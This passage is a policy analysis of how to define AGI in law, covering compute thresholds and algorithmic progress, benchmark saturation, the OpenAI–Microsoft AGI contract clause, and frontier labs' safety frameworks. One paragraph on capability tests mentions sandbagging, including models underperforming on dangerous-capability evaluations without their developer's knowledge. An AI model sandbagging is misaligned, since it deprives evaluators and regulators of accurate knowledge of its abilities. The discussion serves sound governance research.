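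Reasoning models also use computing power each time they answer a question. This is called inference, and a threshold based on training compute does not count it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute about a hundredfold by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than would be most efficient. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could, with enough inference, perform like a model trained with 10^26 that answers quickly.

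They recommend that regulators take inference into account. This seems difficult because the amount of compute used depends on the user. One customer may pay for a few seconds of reasoning and another for several days, with the same model. A regulator could count the longest reasoning time the developer sells, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can run for as long as they like.

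### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training to reach today. Developers keep finding better methods and data, so they will need less compute later. If the requirement falls threefold a year, they will need a ninth as much after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, they will need one thirty-sixth, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

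At either rate, the new model would fall below the 10^26 line in S. 2938 and in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. At threefold, it would still be just above 10^25, where the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. But the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer could in good faith report 0.9 × 10^25 for this model and fall below the EU's line. At sixfold, the model's actual compute would be below both lines.

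The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, as 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks models can complete. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

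Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained a higher figure, estimating that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold each year. They fitted a single scale of capability, C, to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly reduction in compute by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

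That result depends heavily on k. Using Meta's Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold improvement, and using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Across the three families that Ho and colleagues used, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports algorithmic progress of 16-fold to 60-fold per year. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and includes gains from later stages of training. This is arguably the right quantity for a law concerned with who else can build a dangerous system, though fitting a line through a few record-setting models gives noisy results. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

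The table applies these rates to the same 10^26 capability.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall | FLOP needed after two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper led by Ho | 2.83-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 8.2 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
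| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 16-fold to 60-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 | 10 to 7 months |

At the highest rate, training the model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the threshold at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

The example also assumes, probably wrongly, that the saving is the same for large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the measured gains to two changes that help more in larger runs, one in network design and one in the balance between model size and data. Its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, so the figure for larger runs is a long extrapolation. If it holds, a developer working far below the frontier would save less than the table suggests.

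*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of the same pattern. Researchers were scaling up, so they may have found methods that favour large training runs, and they might find methods that favour small ones if their compute were limited. A legal threshold is a mild limit of this kind, and would give developers a new reason to learn how to build capable models just below it.

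A legislature can respond by lowering the threshold, but this only works for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training would eventually move to small computing clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough for such training, compute thresholds would probably be unworkable.

### How fast a fixed score ages

A benchmark measures ability more directly than training compute does, so a model that scores high enough still meets the threshold even if better training methods reduce the compute it needs. But a score that seems out of reach when legislators choose it can soon become ordinary.

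FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, shows how quickly scores on a benchmark can rise. Weitzel recounts in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI's o3 model scored over 25% in December 2024, up from 2% for the best model three months earlier. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added a harder fourth tier in July 2025. The best model solved about 5% of it at first. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

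ARC-AGI-2 became outdated almost as fast. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2025, the leading systems scored in single digits, and the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. In February 2026 Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the competition limited what entrants could spend on computing. ARC Prize had a successor ready a month after Google's announcement.

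If Congress had defined AGI in July 2025 as a score of 90% on FrontierMath's fourth tier, the definition would have seemed extremely demanding. Fourteen months later, Astra would have met it through its mathematical ability, regardless of its failings in other areas.

Correcting errors in a benchmark could also push a developer across a legal threshold without any change to its system. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the fourth tier. When an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, even a perfect system could not score above 90%. Once the test's owner corrected them, every good model's score would rise.

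On a 43-problem benchmark, 39 correct answers score 90.7% and 38 score 88.4%. Under a 90% rule, a developer's liability could therefore depend on whether one proof was valid, an unusual question for a jury to decide.

Combining many benchmarks would reduce these problems. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that uses the approach of Ho and colleagues, and it can keep rising after any one test is saturated. But a single number hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better at coding and worse at some visual tasks than their overall rating predicts. Somebody also has to choose the benchmarks, and the index's managers could roughly double a test's weight by splitting it in two, without adding a question. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI published a new statistical method for the index, so a statute that relied on it would have to specify which version governs.

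### Revenue, dangerous abilities and rank

Money is the easiest proxy to audit, but it is the least informative about the model. California applies its strictest frontier duties only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more, which spares small companies the paperwork. Revenue would be a poor test for AGI, though, because a laboratory could build the technology long before selling it. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build what its name describes, had no product to sell in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft once reportedly used profits of $100 billion as a test for AGI, which has the same flaw.

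Spending on training follows the technology more closely, but prices change. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about the price of chips. At that price, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold without being covered, because the run cost too little. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so this would have become easier every year.

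Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what legislators fear, but they are also the hardest to rely on when the result carries a penalty. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's performance, and that testers can't easily prove a model lacks an ability. Developers rarely have a reason to lower their scores on benchmarks meant to impress customers, but if a high score brought legal duties, a developer could choose tests its model is likely to fail, or train the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models might even sandbag without their developer's knowledge.

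Drafters can also define the covered models by comparing them with other models. The EU's AI Act refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the industry advances. An early draft of SB 1047 used a fixed comparison. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have solved the efficiency problem, since a model that reached the same ability with less compute would still count. But no publicly known model had used that much compute in 2024, so a court would have had to compare a real system with a hypothetical one.

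The EU's comparison with the current leading models avoids relying on hypothetical ones, but it tracks a model's rank rather than how dangerous it is. If every leading model became able to help build a weapon, last year's leader might eventually drop out of the category while keeping that ability. The current leaders would always be in the category, even if all of them were safe.

### Keeping a threshold current

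Congress can amend a number in a statute at any time, but it rarely revisits technical definitions on schedule. It could let an agency update the number instead. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that by default the agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments before it changes a binding definition. Estimates of how long this takes range from six months to over four years, with an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 at the Food and Drug Administration.

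These delays matter when the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Suppose an agency chooses exactly the right compute threshold on the day it starts work. If efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, the threshold will be 5 to 15 times too high after 1.5 years and about 47 to 530 times too high after 3.5 years.

Congress can shorten the process, for example by letting an agency issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. Agencies can also skip the usual steps for "good cause". One agency relied on that exception for decades to set weekly volume limits for farm produce, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. AI progress is hard to predict too, but Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that an agency's definition of frontier AI could be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which courts use to stop agencies from deciding matters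 of great economic or political significance without clear authorisation from Congress. S. 2938 avoids some of this risk by requiring Congress to approve a new definition, but this brings back the delay.

An automatically indexed threshold could change without a new decision. Heim and Koessler describe one set at, for example, a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. This would keep the law focused on a few leaders, but the threshold would rise as training runs grew, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. A statute could instead divide the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Congress would then have to write a rate into law, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

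A standards body could update the tests, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one to set benchmarks. In the US, an agency's regulation can adopt only a particular version of a standard, so the agency has to act again when the standard changes. Congress can adopt future versions in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private organisation's list of medicines. If Congress did the same for AGI, a private body could change what the law forbids, and a court might object if breaking that law could lead to prison.

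The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that Congress should replace fixed numerical thresholds altogether. The Center objects that the threshold of 10^26 operations has no strong technical basis and that efficient and distilled models can fall below it and escape coverage. No model on the market had reached the threshold when the Biden administration introduced it in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the Center cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

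Moving the threshold can't resolve both complaints. Raising it would exclude many of the 200 models but also miss more efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. This is a good argument against relying on any single compute figure. The Center wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to consult industry, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This proposal would target the right thing, but it would face the difficulties of capability testing, and the Center doesn't explain how a regulator would know which models to test.

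### Compute as a first filter

Compute is still useful for choosing which models to test. Heim and Koessler accept that it is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but each of these relationships is loose. They would therefore use compute only to determine which developers must notify the government, test their models and take a few precautions. A developer could drop the precautions if the tests found little danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it pays for a full assessment of the site.

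This approach limits the harm from a mistake when the evidence is weak. If a harmless model crosses 10^26, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. The testing programme in S. 2938 roughly fits this approach, although its fines for refusing to take part are severe. The Sanders–Casar pause does not, because a developer would have to stop at 10^25 whether or not the model was dangerous.

A filter can still miss a small, dangerous model, and later tests can't correct that if nobody runs them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission act on its own initiative to designate a model as posing systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A law on AGI could similarly require tests of every model above a compute line and of any other model that an official has good reason to suspect. The tests would still need a definition of AGI, which a compute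 total cannot supply. Grok 3 passed 10^26 a year and a half before Brockman and Huang made their announcements, but that did not settle whether AGI had arrived.

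## What happened when OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contract term?

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a partnership with terms that depended on whether AGI had been achieved, though no one had a reliable test for it. They changed the terms several times, and in April 2026 they removed most or all of the AGI trigger. No other AGI clause is as well documented, but the record is uneven. The companies published short announcements, and the original contract became public in court. Much of the rest comes from journalists' accounts of confidential documents.

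### The 2019 agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing but thought building a product would distract it from research. OpenAI (2019) said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

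The announcement described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract instead defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does, by whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Most paid work doesn't require a world expert, so a system could meet the contract's definition and still fall well short of the announcement's description. The 36-page agreement became public in spring 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had earlier asked a court to find that GPT-4 was AGI.

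OpenAI later stated publicly that "the board determines when we've attained AGI," as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. This was the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and it had six members at the time, as VentureBeat reported. Once the board decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) would not cover that system.

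Under OpenAI's published wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft could continue to use existing models but risked losing access to later ones, and that the contract barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. According to the software developer Simon Willison, AGI would have voided all of Microsoft's commercial IP rights under the contract, but OpenAI's published wording is less severe.

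These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it would no longer have to share its most valuable system. Microsoft's licence covered everything OpenAI built before the declaration, so Microsoft would benefit from a later one. Fortune (2025) reports that some observers saw the board's power as leverage for OpenAI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

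OpenAI could reply that a charity's board made the decision, and that its for-profit arm was legally bound to pursue the charity's mission. That might reassure the public, but the board was still part of one of the two parties. OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing power also gave it a practical reason for restraint. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

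### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage of that report. Under the reported test, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The agreement was confidential, so its exact wording may differ from the report's.

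Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, presented as evidence in Musk's trial, set a target of $92 billion for the return on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so it was aiming for roughly seven times its money. Microsoft's target is close to the $100 billion in the reported test, but that test counts what several investors could claim together. Bloomberg's report doesn't link the two figures.

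A profit test measures something different from intelligence. Suppose a system brings in $60 billion a year and costs $40 billion a year to run. It makes $20 billion a year, so its total profit reaches $100 billion in five years. If a rival then releases an equally good system and OpenAI has to cut its prices by a third, revenue falls to $40 billion a year and the profit disappears. The system is as capable as before, but it is no longer on course to pass. A much less capable system could pass if it held a monopoly or sold a lot of advertising.

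The Charter's definition also refers to economic value, but it depends on whether a machine does the work better than people, regardless of who earns the money. A laboratory that gave such a machine away would have built AGI under the Charter but might fail the profit test.

The reported wording also makes the test harder to audit. Accountants can check what OpenAI has earned, but deciding whether its systems have the "ability" to generate $100 billion requires forecasts of prices, costs and competition, and the parties could dispute every assumption.

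Reports also differ on how the profit test affected the board's power. According to The Information, AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems could generate the profits, so the board could not have declared it earlier because a model was impressive. This would have protected Microsoft from the premature declaration it reportedly feared. TechRepublic instead describes the declaration and the profit threshold as alternatives, either of which could end Microsoft's access to future models. In that case, the profit test would not have protected Microsoft from the board.

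### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on 11 September. The final agreement followed on 28 October and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.

Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) summarised them, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI thus remained the trigger authority, and the panel became the review authority. The contract set the consequences in advance.

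| Term of the October 2025 agreement | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | The end of 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Verification by the panel or the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| The share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Verification by the panel |
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights, and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" |
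| Limits on the compute of models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | A declaration of AGI |

Much less now depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep the models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and it could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But large sums were still at stake. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put the revenue share at about 20%, so verification of AGI would have saved OpenAI roughly $2 billion on every $10 billion of later revenue.

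The published terms also depend on different events for when each provision ends. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had confirmed it in September. The compute limits on Microsoft would have ended in March, and the revenue share in September. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, which could mean either month, or an earlier day when the system first met the definition. It is also unclear whether the compute limits would have returned if the panel had rejected the declaration. The full contract may answer these questions, but the summary doesn't.

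Under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the panel's review, by declaring that it had reached AGI. This makes sense in a contract where one party gains from declaring early and the other mainly needs protection from a false declaration. But if a safety law restricted AGI, a panel that had to wait for the developer's declaration might never meet.

### What the companies left unpublished

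The October announcement set out the financial consequences of verification in some detail, but left out almost everything about how verification would work:

- The definition of AGI. The announcement doesn't say whether the 2019 wording, the reported profit test or something new applied.
- The panel's members. Neither their names nor their qualifications appear. Economists and computer scientists might judge the same system differently.
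- The appointing body. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If OpenAI picked the whole panel, "independent" would mean much less.
- The standard of proof. A panel that had to find AGI more likely than not could approve a system that a panel requiring near-certainty would reject.
- Any appeal. The announcement doesn't explain whether the losing party could challenge the result in court, or whether OpenAI could try again with its next model.

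Some press coverage filled these gaps with guesses. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two companies would appoint the panel, a detail that isn't in the announcement. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* called AGI "a formal, technical milestone" under the deal and described what a system would have to do to qualify, but the companies had published no criteria. TechRadar also acknowledged that nobody knew who would choose the panel or how the panel would decide.

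The missing details may well have been in the contract. Two companies with their own lawyers can be bound by a definition without publishing it. But a criminal statute's definitions must be public so that the people who have to obey it can read them.

Both chief executives had expressed doubts about an AGI milestone before they signed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Earlier that year, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The contract still needed a single event, because a revenue share has to stop on a particular day.

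The contract also needed a way to distinguish a declaration from a casual remark. Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters. The companies evidently did not treat this as a declaration, since the revenue share continued. The published terms don't specify what form a declaration had to take.

OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement about their agreement on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but did not reveal the definition. The 2019 definition became public a few months later at Musk's trial. No text of the 2023 or 2025 definition appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether the panel would have measured AGI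 by skills, jobs or dollars.

### The amendment of April 2026

Two months after confirming the AGI process, the companies changed the agreement again. Under the amendment of 27 April, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

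Many commentators concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the "until AGI" condition on payments had ended. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, also reported that there was no longer an independent panel. Willison thought the clause was dead too, but added "as far as I can tell".

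The caution is justified because the announcement does not mention the panel, a definition of AGI or a declaration that AGI has been reached. The panel clearly no longer has a role in the revenue share, which now ends on a set date or when payments reach a cap. It also has no role in Microsoft's exclusive rights, because the licence is no longer exclusive and Azure has lost its monopoly. The licence to models and products already had a fixed end date.

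Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement covers IP "for models and products" and doesn't mention research. If the old research term survived, the panel could still end those rights early. If the companies removed or replaced it, the panel probably has no remaining role. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which suggests the term is gone, but he was answering a reporter's question, and the public record doesn't establish whether the panel still has a function.

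The companies said they made the change for simplicity, flexibility and certainty. They did not say that they had failed to agree on a definition or that either feared a declaration, and the amendment also gave each company things unrelated to AGI. The episode therefore doesn't show that the trigger failed because it was vague. It also doesn't show whether an expert panel would work, because there is no public record of a formal declaration or of the panel ever judging a system.

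### Lessons for a statute

Before the amendment, Reuters had argued that the vague clause and the sums at stake made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable". It pointed to catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster and leave investors with the loss. One bond with vague terms led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, such as wind speed at a specified place. Buyers of biotechnology companies also use observable triggers, agreeing to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

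In the drug example, the buyer and seller don't have to define a safe and effective drug, because a public agency makes that decision for its own reasons and under its own procedures. No agency certifies AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft had to create a panel to do it. They eventually avoided the predicted dispute by tying the payments to a year and a sum of money, which an accountant can check.

They could do this because each could release the other from the old terms. A developer and a regulator can't agree to ignore a statute, and the public it is meant to protect can't negotiate new terms with the developer. If the statute's definition fails, the legislature has to amend it or a court has to interpret the existing wording. Replacing AGI with a date would also make little sense in a safety law. It is reasonable to stop sharing revenue in 2030, but the year has no bearing on whether a system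 is dangerous.

A legislature could borrow the October agreement's use of a fixed end date. Microsoft's research rights would have ended after 2030 even if nobody had agreed that AGI had arrived. A statute could require a developer to submit its systems for review by a fixed date, or earlier if someone found that a threshold had been crossed. The date would prevent a disagreement over the definition of AGI from postponing the review forever, though it would not settle the definition.

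The public also had little say in these changes, although OpenAI had presented its board's power over AGI as part of a structure meant to benefit humanity. Aguilera Briones proposes examining any AGI threshold by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks from outside and who can revise it. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft held all of these roles except the outside check, and they did not disclose who would choose the outside checkers.

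State officials examined OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Bonta's statement didn't mention the test for AGI.

AGI may also be a term in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large part of that investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman had told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, but a payment triggered by AGI would be consistent with that. If the report is right, OpenAI would again have a financial reason to declare AGI early, at least until it goes public.

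## Which thresholds do developers now judge for themselves?

OpenAI and Microsoft have largely removed AGI from their contract, but other thresholds still affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. Developers wrote most of these thresholds in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy, but both states let the developers choose the thresholds.

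### Auditing a threshold

Aguilera Briones asks five questions about an AGI threshold, covering authorship, interest, certification, outside checks and revision. The same questions apply equally well to these policies.

Aguilera Briones scores definitions on technical criteria but leaves these five answers unscored, because a label such as "partly independent" would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The auditor records facts and does not infer from a financial interest that a threshold is wrong or that its author acted strategically. The auditor also records the kind of interest, because a researcher attached to a theory is in a different position from a company with a product to sell.

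Revision raises several questions, including who approves a change, whether outsiders can contest it and who represents the people it affects. A company can publish a complete history of its changes without giving anyone else a say in them.

A developer can release a model sooner, and with fewer safeguards, if it finds that the model is below a safety threshold. Its interest is therefore the reverse of OpenAI's under the Microsoft contract.

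### OpenAI's route from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development too. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

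None of these thresholds is defined as AGI, although the document opens with OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. The self-improvement threshold comes closest, whereas a model could cross the biology threshold and still be poor at most human work.

The first tests are automated, and for each one OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best harness available. Where a model could get two different scores, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI therefore aims for the higher one. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

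Staff report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not just the scores. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to deploy the model.

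OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can reject the group's advice and accept the remaining risk itself, or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. This is the closest the framework comes to an appeal, but no outsider has a right to request a review. Employees can report suspected violations and request a summary of the test results.

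For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its findings in each category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. As with other decisions, the advisory group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework, and leadership decides.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax the safeguards that a threshold triggers, without changing the threshold, if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

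### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not yet list sufficient safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached that level. For Critical cyber ability, OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified such safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version of the rules.

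OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes reviews at more stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before outsiders can use it. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board's committee may oversee them. The post mentions no outside body that can overrule the decisions.

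Outside organisations are gaining more access to OpenAI. Under its 2025 framework, the company would bring in third-party testers only if it thought a model warranted deeper testing and suitable testers were available. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors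 can ask to speak to other staff. The reported terms cover what assessors may see and whom they may question, but do not mention any power to reverse a finding.

Accounts also conflict over who runs the tests inside OpenAI. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

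### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a process much like OpenAI's. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, staff tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had reached a threshold. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

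Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and reorganised it around regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Aguilera Briones finds that Anthropic still handles certification internally, but credits it with a public log of changes and a stated ambition of independent external review. This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, although the stated ambition does not give anyone a right to challenge Anthropic's findings.

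Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, it runs tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Staff then prepare a response, which can include a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For models that have reached a critical level for misuse, the company allows a general release only after an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate. The previous version of the framework named several bodies that could approve a response, including the company's own AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if it judges that a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

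| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the threshold and has an interest in the verdict? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Who runs the tests? | Its staff, with outside testers when it sees a need | Its staff, with some outside testing | Its staff, with some outside testing |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety staff and consulted experts | Internal safety staff |
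| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in version 2.2; still an internal decision in version 3 | An internal governance body |
| Who can verify the finding or hear an appeal? | The board can reverse it; outside assessors have limited access | The board and the Trust were informed under version 2.2; external review is an ambition in version 3 | Internal bodies |
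| What does the company publish? | Results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports and a log of changes | Model cards and reports on its safety tests |
| Who can change the threshold? | Leadership, on the group's advice | The board, after consulting the Trust, in version 2.2 | Google DeepMind |

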